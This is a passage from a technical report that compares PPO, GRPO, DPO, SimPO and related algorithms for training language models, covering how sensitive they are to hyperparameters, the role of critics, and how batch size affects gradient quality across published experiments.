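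In some of these variants, performance levelled off once the team had tuned three of the four settings. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) describes a similar pattern for other algorithms used in robotics and games, with a few settings usually accounting for most of the variation. On 54 Atari games the learning rate mattered most for every algorithm, but on control tasks the most important setting could change from one environment to the next.

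A long list of settings is weak evidence that an algorithm needs heavy tuning. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) rates PPO's tuning burden as high, with "often 12+ interacting choices", and GRPO's as moderate to high. These ratings reflect the number of choices and experts' warnings about them, so they don't show how many of PPO's choices can stay at their defaults.

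### Where PPO's reputation comes from

Ahmadian and colleagues cited *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) when they called PPO difficult to tune. Engstrom's team had trained simulated walking robots with policy networks of two 64-unit layers. They found nine additions in OpenAI's standard PPO code that the original PPO paper barely described or left out, such as rescaling the rewards and lowering the learning rate during training.

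The additions mattered more than the choice of algorithm. On a one-legged hopping robot, they raised PPO's score from 2,142 to 2,513 and the score of its predecessor, TRPO, from 2,043 to 2,466. With the additions, the two algorithms were only 47 points apart. PPO without clipping also did well once the team had tuned the additions. *Back to Basics* reported a similar result four years later.

This is strong evidence that PPO depends on details of its code, but it doesn't measure how much performance PPO loses when the learning rate is wrong. Engstrom and colleagues cite earlier work by Henderson and others on that question. They suggest that PPO is sensitive to the learning rate because clipping has no effect on the first gradient step of each batch, so the optimizer alone determines how far that step moves the policy. A learning rate that is too high can take the policy past the clipping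 limits before clipping has any effect.

Several of the nine additions hardly apply to RLHF. One rescales a robot's sensor readings, for example, but a language model's inputs are tokens. Another sets a new network's initial weights, which RLHF doesn't need because it starts from a pretrained model. Reward scaling and learning-rate schedules do apply.

Few studies directly measure how sensitive PPO is to its hyperparameters on language models, and their results suggest it is easier to tune than its reputation implies. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) compares PPO with KLQ, an algorithm that learns the value of each possible next token, over a range of learning rates on TL;DR and HH. The default in Hugging Face's TRL library, $1.4\times10^{-5}$, worked well for both algorithms on both datasets. KLQ was, if anything, slightly less sensitive to the learning rate. The best $\lambda$ for KLQ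 was close to the usual 0.95, which conflicts with Ahmadian and colleagues' finding that PPO does best at 1, although the algorithms differ.

A default that works on two datasets with the same code may still fail elsewhere. TRL's default learning rate for PPO is 140 times the rate that worked best on two of Spangher and colleagues' three tasks. The teams used different models and code, so a developer who copies PPO's learning rate from a published run could easily be far from the best value.

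*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) reports that a higher learning rate made PPO's accuracy rise sooner but fluctuate more. The researchers expect the same effect in policy-gradient methods generally.

PPO's reputation also affects how much tuning each algorithm gets. *Exploiting Tree Structure for Credit Assignment in RL Training of LLMs* (2025) describes PPO as "highly sensitive" and reports a wide search for good PPO settings on a 1.7-billion-parameter model. It then uses those settings as the starting point for GRPO and two related algorithms. If GRPO needs little further tuning after that, it is partly because of the search done for PPO.

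GRPO has no critic to tune, but some of its settings can still make training fail. In *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, GRPO's learning curves changed noticeably with the upper clipping limit, while DPPO performed about as well when its limit was doubled or tripled. *What Broke & Why* gives a safe learning-rate range of only $5\times10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ for a 14-billion-parameter model trained with a variant of GRPO, and warns that $10^{-5}$ makes small models collapse.

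According to the guide, GSPO needs a clipping range of about 0.0003, and the calculation breaks down immediately at 0.2, the usual value for GRPO. GSPO is a relative of GRPO that clips one ratio for the whole completion instead of one for each token. A badly chosen clipping range may also explain why another variant, CISPO, scored almost zero in Li's experiments, where clipping affected 73–85% of the data.

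### Equal grids for 17 algorithms

Spangher and colleagues compared 17 algorithms in more than 3,500 training runs, all with 2-billion-parameter Gemma models. They used three tasks: TL;DR with a reward model, TL;DR with a rule-based reward for short summaries that overlap with human-written ones, and HH with a reward model. For each algorithm and task, they tried all 27 combinations of three learning rates ($10^{-7}$, $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-5}$), three KL penalty weights (0.05, 0.1 and 0.3) and three values of one algorithm-specific setting.

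A 7-billion-parameter Gemma model then compared the best version of each algorithm with the starting model on 200 prompts. The table gives the percentage of comparisons the trained model won.

| Algorithm | TL;DR | HH |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75 | 68 |
| REINFORCE with baseline | 69 | 69 |
| DPO (online) | 69 | 69 |
| IPO | 69 | 51 |
| Best-of-n fine-tuning | 68 | 58 |
| REINFORCE | 64 | 67 |
| PPO | 58 | 59 |

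The team concludes that algorithms like REINFORCE do better than PPO without its complexity. It lists IPO and best-of-n fine-tuning among the leaders, but both did slightly worse than PPO on HH. Only GRPO, REINFORCE with a baseline and DPO were well ahead of PPO on both tasks.

With 200 prompts, two equally good models can differ by about 9 points by chance. PPO trailed REINFORCE with a baseline by 11 and 10 points, which is probably a real difference, but it differed from plain REINFORCE by 6 and 8 points, which could be chance. The paper describes the baseline as typically the expected reward from the current state, which a trained critic may have supplied, so this result supports training without a critic less clearly than GRPO's does.

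The judge was right about 70% of the time. If its mistakes were random, even a model that was always better would win only 70% of comparisons, and the measured differences between algorithms would be less than half the real ones. GRPO's 75% win rate is above that maximum, which could be due to chance, a bias in the judge towards GRPO's style, or comparisons that were easier than those used to measure the judge's accuracy.

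The team collected new preferences during training, so DPO's strong result doesn't apply to the usual offline version. Their implementation must also differ from standard DPO in another way, because the best value of $\beta$ was 0 on both summarisation tasks. In the standard loss, $\beta=0$ makes the gradient zero, so the policy wouldn't learn.

The equal grids also helped PPO less than they seem to. The third PPO setting in the sweep was the sampling temperature, which controls how random the completions are, so the team didn't sweep $\lambda$, the clipping range or the critic's learning rate. A practitioner with 27 runs would also have to leave most of PPO's settings untuned, so an equal budget is a reasonable test, but only if the runs go to the settings that matter most.

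Spangher and colleagues' sweep produced the data needed to measure sensitivity, but they published only the best settings, not the scores of the other combinations. The best settings still hint at how sensitive each algorithm is. The table below lists values in the order TL;DR with rules, TL;DR with a reward model, and HH.

| Algorithm | Learning rate | KL weight | Third setting |
|---|---|---|---|
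| REINFORCE with baseline | $10^{-7}$ on all three | 0.05 on all three | Temperature 1 on all three |
| REINFORCE | $10^{-7}$ on all three | 0.05, 0.1, 0.05 | Temperature 1 on all three |
| GRPO | $10^{-7}$ on all three | 0.1, 0.3, 0.1 | Group size 20, 10, 20 |
| PPO | $10^{-7}$, $10^{-6}$, $10^{-7}$ | 0.05, 0.1, 0.1 | Temperature 2, 2, 1 |

The same hyperparameter combination was best for REINFORCE with a baseline on all three tasks, so REINFORCE's sensitivity was zero by Adkins and colleagues' definition. PPO's best combination was different for each task.

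This is the experiment's best evidence that a simpler algorithm is easier to tune, but it is inconclusive. PPO's best combination for each of the three tasks may have scored barely higher than a single shared combination would have, and picking the best of 27 noisy runs involves luck. REINFORCE's best learning rate was the lowest on the grid, so with finer steps or lower values, its best settings might have differed between tasks too.

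### DPO across model sizes and datasets

Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO as a method that needs little tuning. Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, tested how much DPO's results depend on the learning rate and $\beta$. They trained Qwen3 models of five sizes, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on about 259,000 comparisons from the Dolci dataset. They used the same grid of three learning rates and three values of $\beta$ for every size, and added other combinations that looked promising. Training and evaluation, including extra tests on Llama models and a second dataset, took 11,849 H100 GPU-hours.

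At 4 billion parameters, the best and worst of the 18 combinations were 295 Elo points apart, which means the best model should win 84.5% of pairwise comparisons against the worst. DPO improved on the starting model by only 176 points, and the worst combinations made the model worse. If the 176 points refer to the best combination, the worst one was about 119 points below the starting model and would beat it only a third of the time.

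Liao, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found much the same with Mistral-7B in *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization*. DPO did fairly well at $\beta=0.01$, but its scores on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, dropped sharply at the other values they tried, in some cases below the starting model's. Mahadik and colleagues also got their best overall results on Dolci at 0.01 for every model size. That was the lowest value on their grid, so an even lower one might have been better.

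Borrowing settings from a smaller model was unreliable. Rankings of the combinations of settings by chat results were fairly similar for the 0.6- and 1.7-billion-parameter models, and fairly similar among the three larger models, but tended to reverse between the two groups. On the average of all 11 benchmarks, the best combination at 1.7 billion parameters was the worst at 4 billion.

Changing the dataset caused similar problems. The team repeated the nine-point grid on UltraFeedback. The middle column of the table shows how much performance was lost by reusing the best Dolci settings on UltraFeedback, where 0 means they were also the best there and 1 means they were the worst. The last column shows how well the ranking of settings after 30% of training on Dolci agreed with the final ranking, where 1 is perfect agreement.

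| Parameters | Loss from reusing Dolci settings | Agreement after 30% of training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.00 | 0.85 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| 4 billion | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| 8 billion | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| 14 billion | 1.00 | 0.63 |

Differences in training length may explain some of the loss. UltraFeedback has about a quarter as many comparisons, so its runs took 469 steps instead of 2,031, and a shorter run may need a higher learning rate to move the policy as far. A developer faces the same problem either way, because a new dataset usually differs in size as well as content.

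Developers also need a reliable way to choose among finished runs. Validation loss, the DPO loss on comparisons held back from training, takes the least compute because it requires no new text, but it was a poor guide. On average, the run with the lowest loss scored about halfway between the best and the worst, and at 0.6 billion parameters it was the worst chat model on the grid. This fits Tang and colleagues' finding that a policy can get better at telling good answers from bad ones without writing better answers.

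The best settings also depend on what the developer wants to improve. At 4 billion parameters, a learning rate of $4\times10^{-7}$ scored best on chat benchmarks, while a rate five times as high scored best on tests of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following. Two AI judges largely agreed on the chat rankings for every model size except the smallest.

Comparing runs at an early checkpoint can save compute. A training run at 4 billion parameters took roughly 100 GPU-hours, so running nine hyperparameter combinations to the end would take about 900. Stopping all nine after 30% of training and finishing only the most promising one would take about 340. At that size, this method would have found the combination with the best average across all benchmarks. Early rankings were less reliable at 14 billion parameters, where it would be safer to finish several runs.

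Mahadik and colleagues used one random seed for each combination, so part of the spread is noise. Their results contradict the idea that DPO works well without tuning, but they tested no online algorithms, so PPO might have an even larger gap between its best and worst settings on the same models.

### SimPO's settings in Li's comparison

Li's two main findings on offline methods are that none of 20 DPO variants significantly beat the original and that SimPO rose from last place to first as models grew. Both findings depend on the choice of settings. Every algorithm used a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ at every model size, and Li reports that the variants otherwise used their published default settings.

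Good settings for SimPO have differed between teams. In *SimPO* (2024), Meng and colleagues searched values of $\beta$ from 2.0 to 2.5 and of $\gamma$ from 0.3 to 1.6. Li's $\gamma$ of 0.5 is within their range, but Li's $\beta$ of 0.1 is a twentieth of their lowest value. *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO* (2024) recommends a $\beta$ of 1.0 to 1.5, while *Dr. SoW* (2024) searched from 10 to 18 and retuned for each dataset because it found SimPO unstable.

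The ratio $\gamma/\beta$, SimPO's target gap in average log-probability per token, makes these choices easier to compare.

| Source | $\beta$ | $\gamma$ | Target gap per token, $\gamma/\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SimPO* | 2.0 to 2.5 | 0.3 to 1.6 | 0.12 to 0.8 |
| *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO* | 1.0 to 1.5 | about 1.2 | 0.8 to 1.2 |
| *Dr. SoW* | 10 to 18 | 0.3 times $\beta$ | 0.3 |
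| Li | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5 |

The target in Li's experiments was at least four times as large as in any of the others. With a target that large, the gradient of the loss hardly shrinks as the policy separates a pair, so SimPO keeps pushing the two completions apart. Its poor results at small sizes and its win at 7 billion parameters are therefore weak evidence of how the algorithm performs with its recommended settings.

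Meng and colleagues report that the best learning rate differs between preference methods and strongly affects the results. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) tuned DPO and a version with normalised rewards on three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. On every model, the normalised version needed a learning rate about three times DPO's. If both had been compared at one fixed rate, either could have lost only because the rate suited the other.

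Mahadik and colleagues found that the ranking of DPO's settings tends to reverse between 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. If good settings change with model size, then using the same settings at every size can reverse the ranking of algorithms, even if their relative performance when well tuned stays the same. Li's reversal may be a real effect of scale, but the experiment doesn't rule out a tuning effect.

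The finding on the 20 variants is also weaker than it sounds. Li ran each variant only five times and applied a strict significance threshold to allow for the many comparisons. A variant whose accuracy varied as much between runs as DPO's would have needed to beat DPO by roughly 6 points to pass, and the best variant, ORPO, was 4.1 points ahead. A bug also stopped many of Li's runs from using their random seeds properly, and 12 of the 20 variants ended with identical losses in all five runs, so the repeats may not have been independent. The experiment makes it unlikely that any variant has a large advantage at these settings on school mathematics, but smaller improvements, or larger ones after tuning, remain possible.

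SimPO removes the reference model that DPO uses, but it can need more tuning. *Pre-DPO* (2025) first tried seven values of $\beta$ for DPO and 12 combinations of $\beta$ and $\gamma$ for SimPO, then tested four learning rates with the two best settings for each algorithm. This took 15 runs for DPO and 20 for SimPO. If SimPO takes 20% less time per run, as Liao and colleagues state, its full search still takes slightly longer than DPO's.

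### Replacing hyperparameters with rules

*ξ-DPO* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows why a $\gamma$ that works well on one dataset can work badly on another. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with SimPO on two kinds of comparisons. When the preferred and rejected completions had similar rewards, lowering $\gamma$ from 6 to 1 raised the win rate from 3.2% to 49.5%. When the rewards were far apart, the same change made almost no difference.

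SimPO may be robust near good values of $\gamma$ and still fail badly far from them. That would reconcile Fan and colleagues' result with *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO*, where SimPO was the most robust of three methods and the best models had a $\gamma$ between 1.0 and 1.4. Fan and colleagues saw the win rate rise only from 46.9% to 49.5% when $\gamma$ fell from 3 to 1, and the collapse came at 6.

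Fan and colleagues' method, ξ-DPO, divides the difference between the two completions' average log-probabilities by the absolute value of their sum, which cancels $\beta$. The remaining setting, $\xi$, is a target for this ratio, and the developer sets it before training by looking at the initial ratios in the data. Fan and colleagues recommend a value that exceeds 90–95% of these ratios if a strong reward model chose the comparisons, and 97–99.9% if the reward model was weaker. The developer still has to decide which case applies and pick a value within the range, but can do so without a training run.

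RMiPO, a method from Liao and colleagues, varies the margin from pair to pair. It estimates how much more the prompt raises the probability of the preferred completion than that of the rejected one, and shrinks the margin from a maximum towards a minimum as that difference grows. They report better results than earlier methods and more than 15% less training cost. However, RMiPO replaces the single setting $\gamma$ with two, the margin's upper and lower limits, and keeps $\beta$.

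*SimPER* (2025) goes furthest in removing hyperparameters. Its loss has no $\beta$, margin or reference model, and simply raises the typical probability per token of the preferred completion and lowers that of the rejected one. The paper calls the method hyperparameter-free, although a developer still has to choose a learning rate and training length. It reports strong results, but Fan and colleagues, who have a competing method, consider SimPER's performance unsatisfactory.

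All of these methods have a learning rate, the setting that most often causes trouble across these studies, so even an algorithm that adds no settings of its own can need a sweep.

### Automated tuning

Developers can also automate the search. Mahadik and colleagues used their recorded runs to simulate several search methods that learn from earlier trials. With enough time for about eight full runs on each of two machines, the most consistent method found slightly better settings than random search. With a budget of about two full runs in total, none beat random search, because the budget ran out before the methods had learned anything useful.

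AI agents can do more of the tuning work. *PostTrainBench* (2026) gives an agent a pretrained model and a limited budget, and lets it choose the data, algorithm and settings. In March 2026, agents could improve a model on a specific target but couldn't match expert teams' general post-training. By November, *TrainExplorer* (2026), a multi-agent system, scored 39.0 on the benchmark, compared with 36.2 for OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol.

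Agents seem to be better at running experiments than at learning from them. *RSI-Prime* (2026) cites a study by Lim and colleagues in which agents repaired code and repeated training runs but rarely changed their original plan in response to the results. TrainExplorer tries to prevent this by first drawing up a range of strategies from the scientific literature, then changing one component at a time so the agents can tell which change helped.

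In *LLM Agents for Automated Post-Training via Structured Recipe Optimization*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) use an LLM agent to list possible datasets, algorithms and training settings, and to propose combinations of them. A statistical model fitted to earlier results then predicts which combination to try next. On six benchmarks, this method raised a 1.7-billion-parameter model's average score to 41.1, compared with 15.4 for the strongest rival system. The search covered data as well as hyperparameters, so the scores don't show how much of the gain came from tuning hyperparameters.

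Automating tuning reduces the expertise it requires more than it reduces the number of training runs. If automated tuning becomes routine, PPO's complexity will matter less, since an agent can keep track of a dozen settings. The cost of each run will still matter just as much, and the simpler algorithms will still be cheaper to run.

### Whether simpler algorithms are easier to tune

Offline DPO and SimPO need careful tuning. Bad settings can erase the whole benefit of DPO, and settings that work well on one model or dataset often fail on another. DPO's advantage is that each run takes little compute, so a developer can run a sweep that would take too much compute with PPO.

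REINFORCE and RLOO are plausibly easier to tune than PPO. They avoid $\lambda$, which made a large difference in Ahmadian and colleagues' experiments, and Spangher and colleagues' best settings for REINFORCE with a baseline stayed the same across three tasks. However, these studies didn't measure how much worse each algorithm performs with default or borrowed settings. GRPO is closer to PPO because it keeps the clipping range and adds a group size.

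To test convincingly how much tuning PPO, RLOO and GRPO need, researchers would run all three on the same models and tasks, vary the settings that matter for each, and publish every score instead of only the best. They would also include PPO with $\lambda=1$ and a critic that starts as a copy of the reward model. If those two choices work across tasks, developers can leave them fixed and avoid much of the extra tuning PPO needs.

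## Training with and without a critic on reasoning and longer tasks

Since 2025, researchers have compared PPO with critic-free algorithms mostly on mathematics, programming and computer tasks, and much less on human preferences. The change came after DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained with GRPO, in early 2025. Its reward for reasoning was verifiable, meaning that a program checked whether the final answer was right, so those problems needed no reward model. According to Wei and colleagues, open-source developers then largely stopped using critics because GRPO takes less memory, is simpler to implement and doesn't depend on a critic's unreliable predictions.

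The runs also became much larger. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an experimental version of DeepSeek-R1, used 100,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning. OpenAI's 2020 summarisation project used about 7,700, on slower GPUs.

### What carries over to preference training

Much of the argument about critics is the same whether a program or a reward model supplies the score. In both cases, a critic takes up the same memory, a baseline leaves the average gradient unchanged, and bootstrapping reduces noise but adds bias.

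But reasoning completions are far longer. At PPO's usual setting of $\lambda = 0.95$, the final reward has a weight of about 5% in the first token's advantage in a 60-token chat reply, and practically none in a completion of a few thousand tokens. Early tokens in long completions therefore get their credit almost entirely from the critic's estimates, so a value of $\lambda$ that is tolerable for chat can fail badly on reasoning.

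Verifiable rewards are also usually all or nothing. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, trained models to produce a particular film quotation and rewarded them only for getting all of it right. Qwen2-7B, which started with about a 3.5% chance of producing the quotation, learned it after 40 steps without progress. Qwen3-1.7B started at about 0.5% and never learned it. At those starting rates, a group of 16 completions would contain at least one success 43% of the time for Qwen2-7B and 8% of the time for Qwen3-1.7B, and a group with no successes gives GRPO no learning signal. A reward model gives partial credit and rarely scores two answers exactly the same, even when both are poor, so preference training seldom has this problem.

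However, a correct answer is a safer target than a high score from a reward model, because a policy can exploit the reward model. The algorithm that does best on mathematics may therefore not train the best chat model.

### JustRL: one stage and fixed settings

By late 2025, critic-free recipes had become complicated in other ways. *JustRL* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2025) lists nine earlier recipes for reasoning models of 1.5 to 1.7 billion parameters. Each used two to seven extra techniques, such as splitting training into stages with different length limits, penalising long answers, or changing the sampling temperature during training.

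He and colleagues used almost none of these. They trained in a single stage with the standard GRPO code from a public library, about 17,000 mathematics problems and a simple answer checker. They kept the learning rate at $10^{-6}$ and used eight completions per problem, no KL penalty and a limit of about 16,000 tokens. Their one extra technique was "clip higher", which raises the upper clipping limit (here from 1.2 to 1.28) so that the probabilities of unlikely tokens can rise further.

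They trained two 1.5-billion-parameter models that other developers had already taught to reason by imitating larger models. The scores are average accuracy on nine mathematics benchmarks.

| Starting model | Before training | JustRL | More elaborate recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 37.7 | 54.9 | 53.1 (ProRL-V2) |
| OpenMath-Nemotron-1.5B | 56.7 | 64.3 | 63.8 (QuestA) |

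ProRL-V2 used nine training stages, and QuestA added hints to the problems, using partial solutions from larger models. JustRL's lead over both is small, but its recipe is much easier to reproduce.

He and colleagues also say that JustRL used half as much compute. They estimate 140 billion tokens for the first model, compared with 280 billion for ProRL-V2, and 110 billion for the second, compared with 260 billion for QuestA. These figures assume that every completion reached the maximum length, although JustRL's completions for the first model averaged only 4,000 to 5,000 tokens for most of training. They also assume that ProRL-V2 and QuestA discarded half of their completions because the attempts at a problem had all succeeded or all failed. Without that second assumption, ProRL-V2's budget would be the same as JustRL's, and QuestA's would be about 20% larger than JustRL's. It is safer to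 conclude that JustRL needed no more compute than the elaborate recipes. It still used a lot of compute, about 11,500 GPU-hours per model.

The team then tried adding two common techniques. A penalty for answers within 4,000 tokens of the limit lowered accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, from 55% to 50%. When they also switched to a more lenient checker, which accepts more correct answers written in unusual formats, accuracy fell to 45%. In both tests the policy's choices became much less varied, and He and colleagues think the penalty pushed it towards short answers before it had explored enough. They suggest that the strict checker may have helped by forcing the policy to be precise. However, they never tried the lenient checker without the penalty, so its own effect is uncertain.

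The most useful result on tuning is that the same settings worked on both models without adjustment. This is better evidence of easy tuning than a short list of hyperparameters, but it covers only two small models and one subject. He and colleagues also took their settings from common practice, so other teams had already done some of the tuning. JustRL shows that GRPO can work without most of its add-ons, but it did not include a version with a critic, so we don't know whether PPO would have done better.

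### Which tricks matter

Researchers often give opposite advice about these add-ons. GRPO divides advantages by the group's standard deviation, but Dr. GRPO doesn't. GRPO averages the loss within each completion, while DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO, gives every token equal weight. In *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested such choices one at a time in the same code. They used base and instruction-tuned versions of the 4- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models on easy, medium and hard mathematics problems.

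Most techniques helped only in some conditions. Removing the standard deviation helped on easy problems, where nearly all the completions in a group get the same reward. Weighting every token equally helped base models but did little for tuned ones. The tuned models had little to gain, since further training raised their accuracy by only about 2%.

Liu, Liu and colleagues then combined two techniques. The first was to subtract the group's mean reward but divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch. The second was to give every token equal weight. Using these techniques with PPO's clipped loss and no critic, they got a higher average score on six mathematics benchmarks than with GRPO or DAPO. They named the method Lite PPO, although it is closer to GRPO by this report's definitions.

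Khatri and colleagues asked which choices still matter after a great deal of training. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mainly on an 8-billion-parameter model, and fitted this curve to the share of problems solved:

$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}$$

$R_0$ is the starting score, $C$ is the compute used so far, and $A$ is the ceiling the score approaches. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute needed for half the total gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises.

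Suppose two recipes start at 0.20 with $B = 1$. The first has a ceiling of 0.50 and reaches half its gain after 1,000 GPU-hours. The second has a ceiling of 0.60 but takes 3,000 GPU-hours to reach half its gain. The first leads 0.35 to 0.30 after 1,000 GPU-hours, but the second leads 0.50 to 0.47 after 9,000, so a comparison that stopped at 1,000 would have picked the recipe with the lower ceiling.

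In the experiments, normalising advantages by group, by batch or not at all gave similar results. The form of the loss and the rounding differences between generation and training mattered more. CISPO and GSPO both had a much higher ceiling than DAPO's loss, although CISPO had scored almost zero in Li's experiments, probably because of a badly chosen clipping range. Using 32-bit precision in the model's last layer reduced the rounding differences and raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61.

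Rounding errors like these would also distort PPO's probability ratios. A team comparing a PPO program with a GRPO program could easily mistake a difference in numerical precision for a difference between algorithms. Khatri and colleagues used a GRPO-like algorithm throughout, so they don't show whether a critic would change the ceiling. They did find that batch size can change it. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, larger batches are less efficient at first but reach higher final performance.

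### Why PPO failed on long answers

Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025) at ByteDance argued in *VAPO* that PPO's poor results on reasoning came from badly trained critics. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on mathematics with ordinary PPO, and the model scored 5 on AIME 2024. DeepSeek had reached 47 with GRPO on a model of the same size, and DAPO had reached 50. During the PPO run, completions shrank until the model answered without reasoning. The Llama model trained with PPO in *Back to Basics* also came to write very short replies, although nobody has established why.

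Yue and colleagues attribute the failure partly to how the critic is initialized. A reward model is trained to score finished text and tends to give unfinished text low scores. A critic copied from it therefore underrates early tokens at first, which makes the advantages too high throughout the completion. Copying the reward model worked well for Huang and colleagues on summaries of a few dozen words, so this choice may suit preference training but fail on long reasoning.

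Their method, VAPO, first trains the critic for 50 steps while the policy stays fixed. The critic then learns from the actual final rewards ($\lambda = 1$), while the policy uses a $\lambda$ that depends on the completion's length $l$:

$$\lambda = 1-\frac{1}{\alpha l}$$

A longer completion gets a $\lambda$ closer to 1, so the final reward doesn't fade faster in long completions than in short ones. A larger constant $\alpha$ means less bootstrapping. By this formula, the usual $\lambda$ of 0.95 corresponds to an $\alpha$ of about 0.33 for a 60-token reply and 0.005 for a 4,000-token solution.

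VAPO also has four changes that don't involve the critic. The table shows the score when the team removed each of the seven.

| Version | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| Full VAPO | 60 |
| Without pretraining the critic | 11 |
| Without a separate $\lambda$ for the critic | 33 |
| Without adapting $\lambda$ to length | 45 |
| Without the higher clipping limit | 46 |
| Without equal weight per token | 53 |
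| Without extra imitation of correct answers | 54 |
| Without several completions per problem | 55 |

The three changes to the critic matter most, which is strong evidence that a badly prepared critic can ruin PPO. The results also suggest that PPO is hard to tune. Its score rose from 5 to 60 only after a specialist team found seven changes, and leaving out one of them lowered it to 11.

VAPO's 10-point lead over DAPO is weaker evidence that a critic is worth having, because VAPO was also trained to imitate correct answers, which DAPO was not and which needs no critic. Without that imitation, VAPO led by only 4 points, or about one problem out of 30. Yue and colleagues also mention Open-Reasoner-Zero, an earlier project that used a critic without any bootstrapping and performed about as well as GRPO and DAPO. *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of VAPO* (2025), a theoretical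 critique, raises questions about how accurate such a critic can be on long reasoning and how VAPO's seven parts interact.

### Batch size and the direction of the gradient

VAPO used 512 completions for each policy update. Wei and colleagues argue in *To Critic Or Not To Critic* that whether to use a critic depends on this number, so comparisons at a single batch size can mislead.

Their explanation is that optimizers such as Adam largely ignore the gradient's length. An algorithm therefore does well if its estimate points in nearly the same direction as the true gradient, the direction that would raise the expected reward fastest. Wei and colleagues measure closeness by the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

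They describe each algorithm by two numbers. The alignment $c$ is the cosine between the algorithm's average gradient and the true one, so it measures the error that would remain with unlimited data. The noise scale $\nu$ is the variance of the estimate from one completion, divided by the squared length of the average gradient. For a batch of $B$ completions, the expected cosine is approximately

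$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}}$$

A larger batch shrinks $\nu/B$ but can't raise the cosine above $c$. PPO's critic typically lowers the noise, but bootstrapping from an imperfect critic lowers the alignment. GRPO avoids this loss of alignment because it has no critic, but its estimates are noisier.

As an invented example, let PPO have an alignment of 0.80 and a noise scale of 100, and let GRPO have 0.95 and 400.

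| Completions per batch | PPO's expected cosine | GRPO's expected cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| 256 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| 631 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 4,096 | 0.79 | 0.91 |

Setting the two expressions equal and solving for $B$ gives the crossover, with $P$ for PPO and $G$ for GRPO:

$$B^*=\frac{\nu_G\,c_P^2-\nu_P\,c_G^2}{c_G^2-c_P^2}=\frac{400\times0.64-100\times0.9025}{0.9025-0.64}\approx 631$$

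PPO's gradient is better below about 630 completions and GRPO's is better above. If both noise scales double, so does the crossover.

Suppose PPO bootstraps less from its critic, so that its alignment rises to 0.93 and its noise scale to 200. The crossover then moves much further, to about 4,400. GRPO gains little beyond that point because its ceiling is 0.95 and PPO's is 0.93, so in practice the two algorithms would look tied.

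Longer tasks should also favour PPO. Without a critic, the gradient for every action in a completion is multiplied by the same final reward, and the random parts of these gradients add up. Wei and colleagues prove that if the reward stays between 0 and 1, the variance of the total gradient is at most proportional to the number of actions. This is only an upper limit, so it doesn't prove that the noise grows with length.

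### More than 1,200 runs

Wei and colleagues tested this account with more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. PPO and GRPO used the same policy loss but calculated advantages differently. PPO used VAPO's length-dependent $\lambda$, with $\alpha$ at 0.1 for heavy bootstrapping and 0.5 or 1.5 for light bootstrapping. At the first token of a long completion, these three values give the actual outcome a weight of almost zero, 14% and 51%, respectively.

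Most of the runs were on two simulated control tasks, swinging up a pendulum and making a two-legged robot called HalfCheetah run. These tasks were small enough to measure the true gradient with about two million attempts. The formula predicted the cosines well, with a typical error of 0.003 for HalfCheetah and 0.015 for the pendulum. As expected, PPO's alignment on HalfCheetah was lower than GRPO's at every checkpoint from update 500 on. PPO's noise scale was lower than GRPO's in only 66 of 90 comparisons, so the critic didn't reliably reduce the noise, even though that is its main benefit.

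GRPO needed larger batches to overtake PPO on longer tasks. On the pendulum, it overtook heavily bootstrapped PPO at a batch size of 4 when an attempt lasted 5 actions, 256 when it lasted 25, and 65,536 when it lasted 200. At the largest batch sizes, GRPO led or tied in 15 of the 18 control comparisons.

In the language-model experiments, Qwen2.5-3B solved mathematics problems in up to 4,096 tokens, with three runs per setting. Qwen3.5-4B worked as an agent running commands in a computer terminal for up to 64 turns and 65,536 tokens, with one run per setting. The table gives average scores on five mathematics benchmarks and two terminal benchmarks.

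| Task and batch size | GRPO | PPO, $\alpha=0.1$ | PPO, $\alpha=0.5$ | PPO, $\alpha=1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 4 | 40.3 | 42.4 | 43.0 | 41.5 |
| Mathematics, 16 | 43.3 | 44.7 | 45.2 | 44.3 |
| Mathematics, 64 | 44.9 | 45.9 | 45.7 | 45.8 |
| Mathematics, 256 | 46.5 | 46.0 | 47.3 | 47.2 |
| Mathematics, 1,024 | 48.3 | 46.3 | 48.1 | 47.9 |
| Mathematics, 4,096 | 48.1 | 46.9 | 48.2 | 48.1 |
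| Terminal, 128 | 29.1 | not tested | 33.8 | 32.0 |
| Terminal, 512 | 32.9 | not tested | 37.5 | 38.8 |
| Terminal, 2,048 | 38.9 | not tested | 39.1 | 38.5 |

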